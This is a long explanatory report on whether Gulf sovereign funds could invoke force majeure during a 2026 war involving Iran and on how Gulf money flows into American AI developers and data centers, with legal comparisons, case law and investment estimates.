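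The Qatari finance minister said that most of the $1.2 trillion had "already materialized," which would be more than $600 billion. The deals announced in 2025 came to $243.5 billion, including aircraft that Boeing will take years to deliver. His claim could be true if Qatar counts older investments or business that American companies do in Qatar, but it is very hard to believe if Qatar counts only new Qatari money in the United States.

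## Whether force majeure clauses could release Gulf investors

The headline pledges of 2025 set no seller, price or delivery date, so a government can abandon one without invoking a force majeure clause. The clauses matter only where a fund or state company has signed a contract to invest, and even then they would help Gulf investors very little. An investor's main duty is to pay, and losing money in a war seldom makes payment impossible. The clauses have been far more useful to Qatar's state gas company, whose cargoes could not leave port.

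### The usual test

*The Middle East Conflict* (Hakim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), written for clients of the law firm Paul Hastings, describes the conditions that most force majeure clauses share. The party seeking relief must point to an event beyond its control, usually of a kind the clause lists, such as war or a blockade. It must show that it could not have foreseen the event when it signed, that the event prevented it from meeting its obligations, and that reasonable care would not have avoided the problem. It must also notify the other side promptly and take reasonable steps to limit the disruption.

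The war easily counts as an event beyond an investor's control. Whether it was foreseeable depends on when the contract was signed. Tension in the Gulf was nothing new in 2025, but as an interviewee in Arab News' *Force majeure* pointed out, people signing contracts would not necessarily have expected the Strait of Hormuz to close. An investor who signed after 28 February 2026 has a much weaker case.

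Most disputes are about whether the event "prevented" performance. Monckton Chambers' *The Iran War and English Law* (2026) gives the example of a strait that is officially open while insurance costs five times as much as before and the crew refuses to sail. The voyage is still possible in theory, so a seller whose clause requires "prevention" may get no relief. A seller whose clause also covers events that "hinder" or "delay" performance would be in a much stronger position. Extra expense alone would normally not be enough under either wording.

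The event must also be the real cause of the failure to perform. In *Classic Maritime v Limbungan* (2019), a company blamed a burst dam in Brazil for its failure to supply iron-ore cargoes. England's Court of Appeal refused to excuse the company because it would not have supplied them even if the dam had not burst. A Gulf fund that was already planning to spend less abroad before the war could face the same problem.

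### English, New York and Gulf law

| | English law | New York law | UAE law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of relief | The contract's own clause | The contract's own clause, which courts read narrowly | The civil code, alongside any clause |
| Relief without a clause | Frustration, if performance becomes impossible, illegal or radically different | Impossibility, or frustration of the contract's purpose | Impossibility, or hardship |
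| Higher cost alone | Rarely enough | Not enough | Enough only if it is exceptional and threatens serious loss |
| What a court can do for a struggling party | Apply the clause, or treat the whole contract as over | Much the same | Reduce the obligation |

English law has no general rule of force majeure, so a party whose contract lacks such a clause has to rely on frustration, which ends the contract permanently instead of suspending it.

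New York courts are at least as strict. In *Kel Kim v Central Markets* (1987), the operator of a roller-skating rink could no longer buy the liability insurance that its lease required. The state's highest court refused to excuse the operator, partly because the force majeure clause did not list that problem. In *407 East 61st Garage v Savoy Fifth Avenue* (1968), the same court considered a hotel that had promised a garage the business of parking its guests' cars, then closed because it was losing money. The court held that financial hardship, even bankruptcy, did not excuse the hotel from its promise. A wealth fund that was only short of cash would therefore probably have a weak case.

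Gulf civil codes are more generous because they give relief even when the contract has no force majeure clause. The UAE introduced a new code on 1 June 2026, during the war. Under its Article 236, a contract ends automatically if force majeure makes performance impossible. If the obstacle to a continuing contract is temporary, either side can seek a change in its terms or ask a court to end it. Article 224 covers hardship, when exceptional and unforeseeable events mean a party can still perform but only at the risk of serious loss. A judge may then reduce the obligation to a reasonable level or cancel the contract. Mayer Brown's *Examining the New UAE Civil Code* (2026) notes that the parties cannot exclude this protection but that the threshold is high.

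The reform probably came too late to affect the contracts under review in March. The law firm Ashurst says the new code applies only to contracts made after it took effect. Randeniya, Bandara and colleagues explain in *The New UAE Civil Code* that under the old code, a judge in a hardship case could lighten an obligation but not cancel the contract. People who signed after 1 June get the wider remedies, but they already knew about the war and would struggle to call it unforeseeable.

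Saudi Arabia's 2023 civil code has a similar hardship rule, which requires the struggling party to first invite the other to renegotiate. Such rules would seldom help a Gulf investor in the United States, because its contracts there usually come under American law. They may not apply even in the Gulf, where English law governs a large share of commercial contracts, according to Hakim and colleagues. Mondaq's *Force Majeure and Contractual Obligations in the Gulf* lists three legal systems in the UAE. One of them, in Abu Dhabi's financial center, applies English common law directly.

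### A gas cargo that cannot leave port

QatarEnergy had about as strong a force majeure claim as a company could have. On 2 March it stopped making LNG after attacks on its plants at Ras Laffan and Mesaieed, and two days later it declared force majeure to affected buyers. Even if it had kept producing, its tankers could not have passed through the Strait of Hormuz. Monckton Chambers uses a stranded Qatari cargo as its example of genuine prevention, because the gas could not be shipped out by any means or at any price. A Saudi oil exporter would have a weaker case, because a buyer could argue that the oil should have gone by pipeline to the Red Sea.

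Legal sources told Energy Intelligence (2026) that some contracts in areas of active conflict exclude war from the definition of force majeure, so that one side bears the risk. A Qatari contract with such an exclusion would give the company no relief for an Iranian attack.

QatarEnergy made its second force majeure declaration because of lasting damage from missile strikes on 18 March. The strikes hit two of its 14 production units, which together could make 12.8 million tons of LNG a year, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes* (2026). The declaration, made on 24 March, applied to some long-term contracts with buyers in Italy, Belgium, South Korea and China, according to The Peninsula's *QatarEnergy declares force majeure on some LNG contracts* (2026).

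Companies that bought Qatari gas to resell then had to excuse their own missed deliveries. Shell, which resells Qatari gas around the world, declared force majeure to its customers, according to three people cited in a Reuters report carried by Profit, *Shell declares force majeure to clients who buy Qatari LNG, sources say* (2026). Each company in such a chain has to satisfy the terms of its own contract, but it can easily reuse the argument because the same cargo is missing at every stage. A Qatari wealth fund cannot use that argument against an American company by claiming that the missing cargo would have paid for an investment, because its contract with that company is for money, which it can get elsewhere.

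Qatar had exported 18 LNG cargoes by the end of August, down from 509 in the same period of 2025, according to MarineLink's *Qatar Extends LNG Force Majeure to Edison, Some Asian Clients* (2026). QatarEnergy renewed its force majeure notices month after month. On 5 December its chief executive, Saad al-Kaabi, said it would keep extending them for as long as shipping through the strait required, according to Kommersant's *Катар предупредил о продлении ограничений на поставки СПГ* (2026).

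A seller that relies on a force majeure clause for a long time can lose customers. In November the Polish energy company Orlen became the first buyer to end a QatarEnergy contract over the missed deliveries. The contract was to run until 2034 and was worth an estimated €570 million in 2026. gCaptain's *Qatar Loses First LNG Customer Since War Disrupted Flows* (2026) explains that buyers typically gain a right to leave after a long series of canceled deliveries. A buyer has reason to use that right before signing a long-term deal with another supplier, because keeping both contracts could leave it with too much gas when Qatar recovers. Orlen also had a financial incentive to leave, because this was one of the most expensive long-term LNG contracts in effect. It kept a second Qatari contract with a different pricing formula.

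### A capital commitment to an American fund

Suppose an American manager calls for another $100 million from the Gulf fund in the earlier example, which had paid $300 million of a $1 billion commitment. The fund only has to transfer dollars, and the fighting around Hormuz doesn't stop a bank transfer in New York. If its government would rather spend the money on salaries or air defense, it is choosing between uses of the money, even if the war forced that choice.

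Many American private funds are limited partnerships under Delaware law. Unless the partnership agreement provides otherwise, the state's statute requires investors to make the contributions they have promised even if they can't because of death, disability "or any other reason". Many agreements leave investors little scope to contest payment. Banks lend to private funds against the investors' unpaid commitments, so they want those investors to pay first and raise any dispute later.

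The same statute allows an agreement to penalize a defaulting investor by reducing its stake, forcing a sale of the stake or taking it away altogether. If the agreement in this example took half the stake, and the stake was still worth what the Gulf fund had paid, default would cost the fund $150 million.

Selling would be much cheaper. If the Gulf fund found a buyer for its stake at a 10 percent discount, it would lose $30 million, and the buyer would take over the remaining $700 million of payments. The fund would normally need the manager's consent, but a manager would usually prefer a solvent new investor to a default. A wealth fund short of cash therefore has little reason to stop paying, even if its lawyers think the force majeure clauses would release it.

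Courts are more sympathetic when something blocks the payment itself. In the UK Supreme Court case *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024), US sanctions on a customer's parent company threatened to delay the customer's dollar payments to a shipowner, and the force majeure clause covered restrictions on money transfers. The customer offered to pay in euros. The court ruled that the shipowner could refuse, because a duty to make reasonable efforts did not oblige it to accept something other than what the contract promised. Gulf wealth funds face no such sanctions, and they hold large sums in dollars outside the region.

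A Gulf government might try to create grounds for force majeure by forbidding its fund to send money abroad. An English precedent is *Czarnikow v Rolimpex* (1979), in which Poland banned sugar exports after a poor harvest and a Polish state trading company could not deliver. The House of Lords accepted the company's force majeure claim because it regarded the company as separate from the government. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, whose chairman is the crown prince, would find that separation harder to prove. It would also need a clause covering government action, which investors' commitments to private funds don't usually include.

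### A share purchase awaiting completion

Buyers of companies often sign months before they pay. *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict would curtail the Gulf's* (Hancock, 2026), an article on wartime dealmaking by Gulf funds, describes a deal that had shareholder approval in April but was due to close between July and September if regulators agreed. A buyer that wanted to withdraw during that gap would usually look for a material adverse change clause, which allows it to do so if something bad enough happens before the deal closes.

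Such clauses mostly protect a buyer from damage to the company it is buying. Suppose a Gulf fund agreed in January 2026 to buy an American data-center operator whose sites are all in the United States. The war has reduced the income of the fund's owner but done little harm to the operator, so the fund would still have to buy it. If the operator also owned data centers in the UAE and Iranian drones had destroyed them, the fund could argue that the clause released it from the purchase.

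Even then, the buyer might lose. Hakim and colleagues note that many clauses exclude general market conditions or industry-wide problems, although a target that suffers much more than its rivals may still qualify. Squire Patton Boggs' *Force majeure and material adverse change* adds that English courts look for a substantial and lasting change, so a few bad months may not be enough. If the buyer refuses to complete without good grounds, the seller can claim damages or ask a court to order the purchase.

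The other closing conditions may offer a better way out. For example, a regulator may refuse approval, or a statement about the target that was accurate in January may be false by July. A reluctant buyer can also do no more to speed up a slow approval than the contract requires.

### A sports sponsorship

A sponsor pays for publicity, so the first question is whether the event took place. If organizers cancel a race in the Gulf because of missile attacks, they cannot provide the publicity, and the sponsor would probably not have to pay for that race. The 2026 World Cup, which PIF was sponsoring, had its venues in North America, where Iranian attacks on Saudi Arabia did not stop anyone from putting up advertising.

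Qatar Airways could argue that its Formula 1 sponsorship has lost its purpose, because advertising is worth little to an airline that can operate few flights. In *Krell v Henry* (1903), an English court excused a man who had rented rooms to watch a coronation procession that was then postponed. The rooms were still available, but he no longer had a reason to rent them. The airline's case would be weaker because its contract runs through 2027 and keeps its name in front of future passengers. Pinsent Masons' *Middle East conflict* notes that a temporary delay rarely frustrates a contract.

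If UAE law governed the sponsorship of a tournament in Abu Dhabi, the sponsor could also ask a judge for hardship relief. It would have to explain how the contract had become more burdensome when the fee is the same as before the war and only the sponsor's income has changed. Letting the contract expire without renewing it would often be simpler, and needs no legal excuse.

### Why a review could still be useful

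Weak legal grounds do not make the March review pointless. Notice deadlines are short, and missing one can destroy a good claim. The Oath's *Force Majeure!* (2026), by two lawyers in Dubai, gives the usual limits in agreements between Gulf authorities and private developers of power and water plants:

| State | Time to give first notice | Further terms |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia | 10 days | No relief if the notice is late |
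| Qatar | 7 business days | If the notice is late, relief starts only from its date |
| Oman | 14 days | The party must also prove the event and its effect |

The shortest of these limits ran out around 9 or 10 March for a party that learned of the war on 28 February. The FT published its report on 5 March, so a government checking its contracts that week was doing what a competent lawyer would have advised. The article recommends sending a protective notice in case of doubt, because an unnecessary one does almost no harm. Hakim and colleagues expected that many of the notices companies were sending would never lead to claims. The review is therefore weaker evidence of a plan to cancel investments than it first appeared.

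Gulf governments also had to worry about claims against them. In the same kind of agreement, the state often buys the plant's output, and if the war counts as a political risk, it may have to pay for power that the plant could not produce. Whether the war counts can depend on the contract's exact wording. Some contracts cover wars "within or involving" the host state, while Oman's cover only hostilities in Oman, so the closure of Hormuz might not count under them. The official quoted by the FT did not specify which contracts governments were checking for force majeure clauses, so they could have included agreements like these as well as investments in the United States.

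The best argument for reviewing investment contracts is that a Gulf investor could use a clause to negotiate a concession, such as a year's delay, even if the clause would fail in court. A private equity manager who hopes for Gulf money in the next fund has good reason to agree when a large investor asks to postpone a payment or reduce a commitment, as does a sports organizer who wants a sponsorship renewed. Lawsuits are slow and public, and neither side can be certain of winning. Squire Patton Boggs notes that some contracts also require the parties to negotiate in good faith when circumstances change.

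An investor risks little by warning that the war may affect its payments. But Monckton Chambers says that if the investor wrongly declares that the war has released it from paying, the declaration may itself be a serious enough breach for the other side to end the contract and claim damages. Barnes Law's *Force Majeure And The Middle East* (2026) makes a similar point. An investor that was only temporarily short of cash could therefore lose the asset.

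### Whether any fund invoked a clause

The main claim that Gulf funds used these clauses comes from Jack Selby, managing director of Thiel Capital, the family office of the technology investor Peter Thiel. He told CNBC around the end of April that funds and companies in the Middle East had begun invoking force majeure to cancel what CNBC, paraphrasing him, called "shipping and business contracts." He named no fund, contract or amount, and he described the cancellation of data centers as a future risk.

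The claim is plausible for companies. Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain had all declared force majeure on energy sales by mid-March, according to Alhurra's *Gulf Economies*, and shipping contracts are an obvious place for further declarations. No public evidence supports the claim about funds, which is the part that would matter to American AI companies. Selby may have heard about private cases, or he may have been describing the energy declarations loosely. He also had a business interest in warning about overpriced AI investments, because he was launching a venture fund that planned to avoid the crowded parts of the technology market.

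TradeBytes, a website that summarized the interview, made the claim more definite by reporting as fact that Middle East funds had begun invoking the clauses. It left out "companies" and added that data-center cancellations could follow. Separate reports of the claim may therefore repeat one investor's remark.

No Gulf wealth fund appears to have publicly invoked force majeure on an overseas investment by early December 2026. Some may have done so privately, since fund agreements are confidential and many disputes go to private arbitration. But a wealth fund that wanted to conserve cash could more easily pause new deals, because a fund manager waiting for a first commitment had no contract to enforce. In ImpactAlpha's *Middle East sovereign wealth financed massive green investments. Now what?*, Rob Day of Spring Lane Capital, an American investment firm, said Gulf investors were "pencils down",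 meaning that they had paused work on new deals.

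## How Gulf money reaches American AI companies and data centers

MGX, Abu Dhabi's technology investor, kept investing in American AI companies after the first strikes on Iran. Over the next nine months it bought more shares in OpenAI and Anthropic and joined a funding round for Databricks, an American company that helps businesses build AI on their own data. It also helped to buy and expand Aligned Data Centers.

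Gulf funds invest in American AI mainly by buying shares in developers, owning part of the data centers and power supply that developers need, or giving money to outside managers such as Blackstone or SoftBank. It is hard to trace how much Gulf investors put in because companies usually announce a deal's total value, not what each investor paid.

A Gulf investor can help to lead a funding round while supplying only a small part of the money. MGX helped to lead a $122 billion round for OpenAI in March 2026 but supplied no more than about 8 percent of it, and probably much less. Humain, a Saudi AI company that put $3 billion into xAI, was the only Gulf investor in the main deals to give an exact figure for its own contribution.

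### Whose money MGX invests

Abu Dhabi began planning MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser whose meeting with Trump preceded the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge. MGX is state-backed, but it now also invests money from other sources.

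On 1 July 2026 MGX closed its first large fund, Fund I, with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion more than its target. The investors came from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (Nagraj 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*). MGX has not said how much each region supplied. If Gulf investors supplied 60 percent, for example, $600 million of a $1 billion purchase by the fund would be Gulf money.

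*MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) describes the money as coming from outside investors, whom Abu Dhabi had not relied on before. That description could also cover Mubadala and other Abu Dhabi state funds, which are legally separate from MGX, so the investors are not necessarily foreign.

The $49 billion also consists of capital commitments rather than cash. According to *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI* (Tolomia, 2026), MGX would have to invest up to $10 billion a year to reach its long-term goal of more than $100 billion in assets. At that pace, Fund I would last about five years.

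Investors may have signed up for the record fund long before July, so its closing in the middle of the war does not prove that the war did not matter. ADGM's *MGX Fund ILP*, an entry in the public register of Abu Dhabi's financial center, gives 8 May 2024 as the date when an MGX fund was established. If that is the legal vehicle for Fund I, MGX could have been collecting commitments for almost two years before the first strikes.

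Not all of the money goes to American AI. By July, Fund I had invested in 14 companies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* names OpenAI, SpaceX and the North American business of Vantage Data Centers, but also TikTok, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and Khazna, which runs data centers in the UAE. A promotional article, UAE Perspectives' *MGX Co-Leads $30 Billion Anthropic Funding Round* (2026), says MGX aims to place up to 80 percent of its portfolio in American projects.

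In September Abu Dhabi's financial center reported more than $100 billion of AI capital. *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?* (Dina, 2026) found that one fund made up half of it and that the announcement described the money as both held and deployed. The fund is evidently MGX's, so adding its $49 billion to the $100 billion would count it twice.

### Shares in AI developers

A private company raises money in rounds, issuing new shares at an agreed price. Rounds are often named by letter, starting with Series A. The "post-money" valuation is the value of the whole company at that price, including the new money.

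| Date | Company and total raised | Gulf investors | Gulf amount | Before or after 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI, $6.6 billion | MGX | Undisclosed | Before |
| September 2025 | Anthropic Series F, $13 billion | QIA | Undisclosed | Before |
| 6 January 2026 | xAI Series E, $20 billion | Humain, QIA, MGX | $3 billion from Humain; others undisclosed | Before |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic Series G, $30 billion | MGX, QIA | MGX discussed "hundreds of millions"; QIA undisclosed | Before |
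| 31 March 2026 | OpenAI, $122 billion | MGX | Part of about $10 billion from a group | After |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic Series H, $65 billion | MGX, QIA | Undisclosed | After |
| August 2026 | Databricks, $5 billion | MGX | Undisclosed | After |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic stock market listing, $81.3 billion | MGX | Undisclosed | After |

MGX has been a shareholder in OpenAI since the 2024 round, according to Akin's *Ruler of Abu Dhabi Chairs MGX’s 2024 Year-End Board Meeting*. In March 2026 it was one of six co-leads in a round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). Lead investors help set the terms, but others may invest far more. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

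Individuals who invested through banks supplied over $3 billion of the remaining $12 billion, so MGX, Microsoft and 23 other named institutions must have invested less than $9 billion between them. An even split would be about $360 million each. MGX probably invested more than that because it co-led the round, but it is unlikely to have supplied most of the money. A week before the round closed, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) put the financial investors' combined contribution at about $10 billion, which is the basis for the 8 percent limit.

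The round's financing had been in preparation for months, but MGX's group was still completing its part in the last week of March, when the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. MGX went ahead despite the war, although it could probably have dropped out with little consequence. At their October board meeting, MGX's directors discussed OpenAI's preparations for a possible listing. OpenAI had not announced a completed listing by then.

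Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, then changed its mind, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). UAE Perspectives traces Abu Dhabi's involvement to a Mubadala investment in 2024. QIA invested the following year.

Sixteen days before the war, Anthropic (2026) announced its $30 billion Series G round, with MGX as a co-lead and QIA among the other significant investors. Two days earlier, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) had reported that MGX was discussing a contribution of "hundreds of millions of dollars". Unless that amount grew before the announcement, MGX supplied less than a thirtieth of the round. By June, according to Semafor, Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing, so MGX's contribution would have covered less than a month of that spending.

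The Series H round in May was more than twice as large, but hyperscalers had already committed $15 billion of it. Anthropic (2026) named MGX as a significant investor, no longer as a co-lead. Zawya reports that QIA also took part. Anthropic did not name it, but the list may leave out smaller contributions. QIA's participation is striking given the strain on Qatar's budget.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, and the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day (Cameron 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). MGX bought more shares in the offering. At the closing price, its whole stake had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion (Varghese 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*).

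The February investment can explain only a small part of that gain. Cameron values Anthropic at $1.27 trillion at the close, just over three times its February valuation, though estimates vary depending on how employees' stock options are counted. On any of these estimates, $1 billion invested in February would have gained perhaps $2 billion to $3 billion. Shares from the May round had risen much less. Either MGX invested far more than Bloomberg's sources expected, or most of the gain comes from shares it acquired earlier, when Anthropic was much cheaper.

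The $20 billion is a rise in the value of shares that MGX already owned, so Anthropic received none of it. Once any restrictions on early investors expire, the listing makes the stake easier to sell than a private holding, which helps a government that worries about cash.

The path of the money is clearest in Humain's investment in xAI. PIF launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centers and AI services. Humain then bought shares in xAI's Series E round, which raised $20 billion against a target of $15 billion. xAI (2026) named QIA and MGX as investors when it announced the round on 6 January, but not Humain. The Saudi investment became public on 18 February, when Humain put it at $3 billion and called itself a significant minority shareholder.

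If the $20 billion total for xAI's funding round includes Humain's money, Humain's share was 15 percent. The combined Gulf share was higher, but outsiders cannot calculate it. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) notes that xAI did not disclose how much each investor contributed or separate equity from debt.

xAI was spending heavily on data centers and on clusters of Nvidia chips, so that is where much of the new money was likely to go. In early February the rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI, and Humain's holding turned into SpaceX shares. By May SpaceX had agreed to let Anthropic use chips in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, its large computing sites. Saudi money that went into one AI developer may therefore have helped to pay for computers that a competitor now uses.

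SpaceX listed in June at a value of about $1.78 trillion and raised $75 billion, a record until Anthropic's listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Gulf Investors Shape Wall Street’s Biggest-Ever IPO* (2026) calls Gulf investors the backbone of the offering. However, only purchases of new shares brought SpaceX new money in June. Humain's converted shares gave it a stake in the listed company but did not add to the amount raised.

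Several other Gulf investors became SpaceX shareholders in a similar way. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that QIA, the Oman Investment Authority and Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal's Kingdom Holding all backed xAI in December 2024. Two Emirati companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi, had invested directly in SpaceX in 2022.

In the autumn, Aramco took 49 percent of Humain and PIF kept 51 percent (Abdel Azim 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). Aramco is to pay $2.6 billion for its stake during 2026. The cash will support Humain's plans for data centers rather than repay the xAI investment. Aramco and PIF now both indirectly own any SpaceX shares that Humain still holds.

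**Other developers.** In August MGX co-led a funding round that valued Databricks at $190 billion (Combs, 2026, *UAE's MGX co-leads Databricks strategic funding round*). It also joined rounds of $2.1 billion and $5 billion for Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, and disclosed the larger one two days before Anthropic's listing. MGX has not published its share of any of these rounds.

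### Data centers and power

An AI developer can spend a Gulf investor's money on salaries, electricity or chips. An investor in a data-center company knows more about what it is paying for, but the headline price can still be misleading because it may include loans, partners' money and payments to earlier owners.

| Date | Project or company | Total | Gulf investor and share | Before or after 28 February 2026 |
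|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Stargate | $500 billion planned | MGX, undisclosed | Before |
| October 2025 | Purchase of Aligned | About $40 billion | MGX, undisclosed | Agreed before |
| By November 2026 | Expansion of Aligned | $5 billion | MGX and partners, no split | Probably after |
| June 2026 | Helix Digital Infrastructure | Over $10 billion committed | KIA, undisclosed | After |

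In October 2025, MGX, BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners, and the AI Infrastructure Partnership agreed to acquire Aligned Data Centers. MGX took part both directly and through the partnership, which it co-founded. None of the buyers has said how much MGX paid.

The partnership planned to raise 30 percent of its money from investors and borrow the other 70 percent. If the Aligned purchase used the same mix, investors supplied $12 billion and lenders $28 billion. If MGX provided a third of the investors' share, it paid $4 billion, a tenth of the $40 billion headline price. The real proportions could be quite different.

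When a company is sold, the money goes to the previous owners, who can spend it on anything. The American AI industry gains only if the new owners expand the business faster than the old ones would have, or if the sellers invest the proceeds in more data centers.

In February 2026 The National (2026) expected the purchase of Aligned to close in the first half of the year. The buyers had announced the agreement in October 2025, which Tolomia mistakenly gives as the completion date. By November they had completed the purchase and committed another $5 billion to expand Aligned, according to Varghese. Such money can pay for land, buildings, cooling and power connections, and a company like Aligned earns it back by leasing the finished space.

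The additional $5 billion promised for expansion is also better evidence of how the buyers felt during the war than the purchase itself, because they seem to have promised it after the fighting began. They had signed the deal to buy the company months earlier and could not easily have backed out.

OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025 as a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. It named SoftBank, Oracle, MGX and itself as the first shareholders and gave SoftBank responsibility for the finances. Patterson describes MGX as a strategic partner. The partners have not published MGX's share, which may be a small part of the $500 billion. If MGX put in $10 billion, as much as it hopes to invest worldwide in a year, it would cover 2 percent of the plan.

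Much of the money is raised site by site. At the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and its investment partners raised money for the buildings, partly from banks. Oracle leases the site and supplies the computing power to OpenAI. A Stargate data center can therefore be built without a direct payment from MGX.

MGX may also have reached Stargate by a side door. Vantage, one of the companies in its Fund I, is developing a Stargate site in Wisconsin. Whether any of MGX's money went into that site depends on how Vantage divided it among its projects. (Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, is a separate project that puts computing capacity in the Gulf.)

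KIA set up Helix Digital Infrastructure in June 2026 with Nvidia, the investment firm KKR and the American power producer Vistra. They chose Adam Selipsky, a former head of Amazon Web Services, to run it. The Middle East Observer's *Kuwait Joins Global Race to Finance AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports more than $10 billion in committed capital but does not give KIA's share.

The choice of partners reflects what a data center needs. Nvidia makes the chips, Vistra generates electricity, and KKR and KIA have long-term capital. A site can't run its chips without enough power, so a power company is a sensible founder.

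The Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) was free to commit money to American data centers even though Kuwait's treasury was already borrowing to cover lost oil income, because the treasury could not yet borrow from the national savings that KIA manages. The commitment may also take years to pay out, in which case the burden in 2026 would be smaller than the full amount.

### Money placed with outside managers

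A wealth fund that doesn't want to choose data centers itself can commit money to a fund run by an investment manager. The manager pools it with money from pension funds and insurers, often borrows more, and buys companies or projects. The American company that receives the investment deals with the manager and may never know that Kuwait or Saudi Arabia supplied part of the money.

PIF's commitment to Blackstone shows how hard the money can be to trace. Patterson lists a $20 billion investment in a Blackstone infrastructure fund among the deals of 2025, but the deal is probably much older. PIF and Blackstone announced a commitment of the same size for the same purpose in May 2017, when Trump visited Riyadh. PIF promised to match what other investors put in, up to $20 billion, so the amount it paid depended on how much Blackstone could raise from them.

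In 2021 Blackstone's infrastructure business and two of its property vehicles bought QTS, an American data-center company, for about $10 billion. PIF's money very likely helped to pay for it, but the $20 billion is little guide to how much. If PIF had supplied half of the infrastructure fund's capital, the fund had taken a third of QTS, and loans had covered half the price, PIF would have contributed about $830 million, or 8 percent of the price. Different assumptions would give a different figure. The infrastructure business also owns pipelines, ports and toll roads that have little to do with AI.

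Some Gulf money may also have entered the developers' funding rounds through asset managers. Blackstone invested in OpenAI in March and in both of Anthropic's 2026 rounds, and funds affiliated with BlackRock joined two of those three rounds. Wealth funds are important clients of such managers, but a manager runs many separate funds, and the one that bought shares in Anthropic may not have Gulf investors. The Gulf share of those rounds could be somewhat larger than the list of named investors shows, but outsiders can't estimate by how much.

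Gulf money placed with an American firm can be invested outside the United States. PIF's partnerships with BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, which Patterson mentions alongside the Blackstone commitment, largely concern investing in Saudi Arabia and its neighbors. The firms earn fees, but the capital mostly stays in the Gulf.

SoftBank's AI investments are the easiest to mistake for Gulf money. PIF committed $45 billion and Mubadala $15 billion to SoftBank's first Vision Fund, a technology fund launched in 2017 with $93 billion, so Gulf states supplied nearly two-thirds of it. SoftBank has since become one of OpenAI's largest investors and the main financier of Stargate. But PIF's 2017 commitment is no reason to count any of SoftBank's $30 billion for OpenAI as Saudi, because SoftBank could have raised that money from other investors, borrowed it, or used its own.

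## What American AI development would lose if Gulf money slowed

If Gulf funds had stopped investing in AI in March 2026, the largest American technology companies could probably have kept building data centers at nearly the same pace. OpenAI and Anthropic would have been hurt more, because they pay for much of their growth by selling shares, and Gulf funds were among the buyers. Smaller companies that build data centers for others had the fewest other sources of funding.

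Some widely repeated figures suggest that American AI depended on the Gulf far more than this. The best known, $2 trillion in Gulf pledges to AI, appears to be a total for all kinds of trade and investment.

### How large the Gulf contribution is

The most detailed figures come from Global SWF, a consultancy that tracks state-owned investors. It put Mubadala's 2025 investment in "AI and digitalisation" at $12.9 billion, KIA's at $6 billion and QIA's at $4 billion, according to Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*. The table compares the $22.9 billion total with the hyperscalers' capital spending, on long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips, and with the money investors put into AI companies.

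| Compared with | Amount | $22.9 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capital spending of four hyperscalers, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 3% |
| Venture capital for AI companies worldwide, 2025 | $258.7 billion | 9% |
| OpenAI's funding round, March 2026 | $122 billion | 19% |
| Anthropic's funding round, May 2026 | $65 billion | 35% |

Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) compiled the first amount from the forecasts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, or $22.9 billion about every ten days. Not all of it is for AI, since about a third of Amazon's spending that quarter was outside its cloud business.

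The 3 percent figure shows how small Gulf deals are next to the hyperscalers' building programs. Amazon and Google wouldn't lose that share of their budgets if Gulf money slowed, because Gulf funds put most of it into other companies and projects.

Venture capital is a closer comparison because, like the Gulf money, it is investment. American companies received $194 billion of the worldwide total given in the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). State-owned investors as a group sent 47 percent of their money to the United States in 2025, according to Global SWF's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). If the three Gulf funds did the same with their AI and digital investments, they put about $11 billion into American companies, less than 6 percent of the $194 billion.

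The last two rows show what the funds could have paid for if they had put a whole year's digital investment into one company. Their real shares were much smaller, at most about 8 percent for MGX in OpenAI's round. Still, the rows help explain why developers wanted Gulf investors, since few others could write checks as large as these rounds needed. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) quotes a leaked 2025 memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a "truly giant amount of capital in the Middle East, easily $100B or more".

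### What the $22.9 billion includes and leaves out

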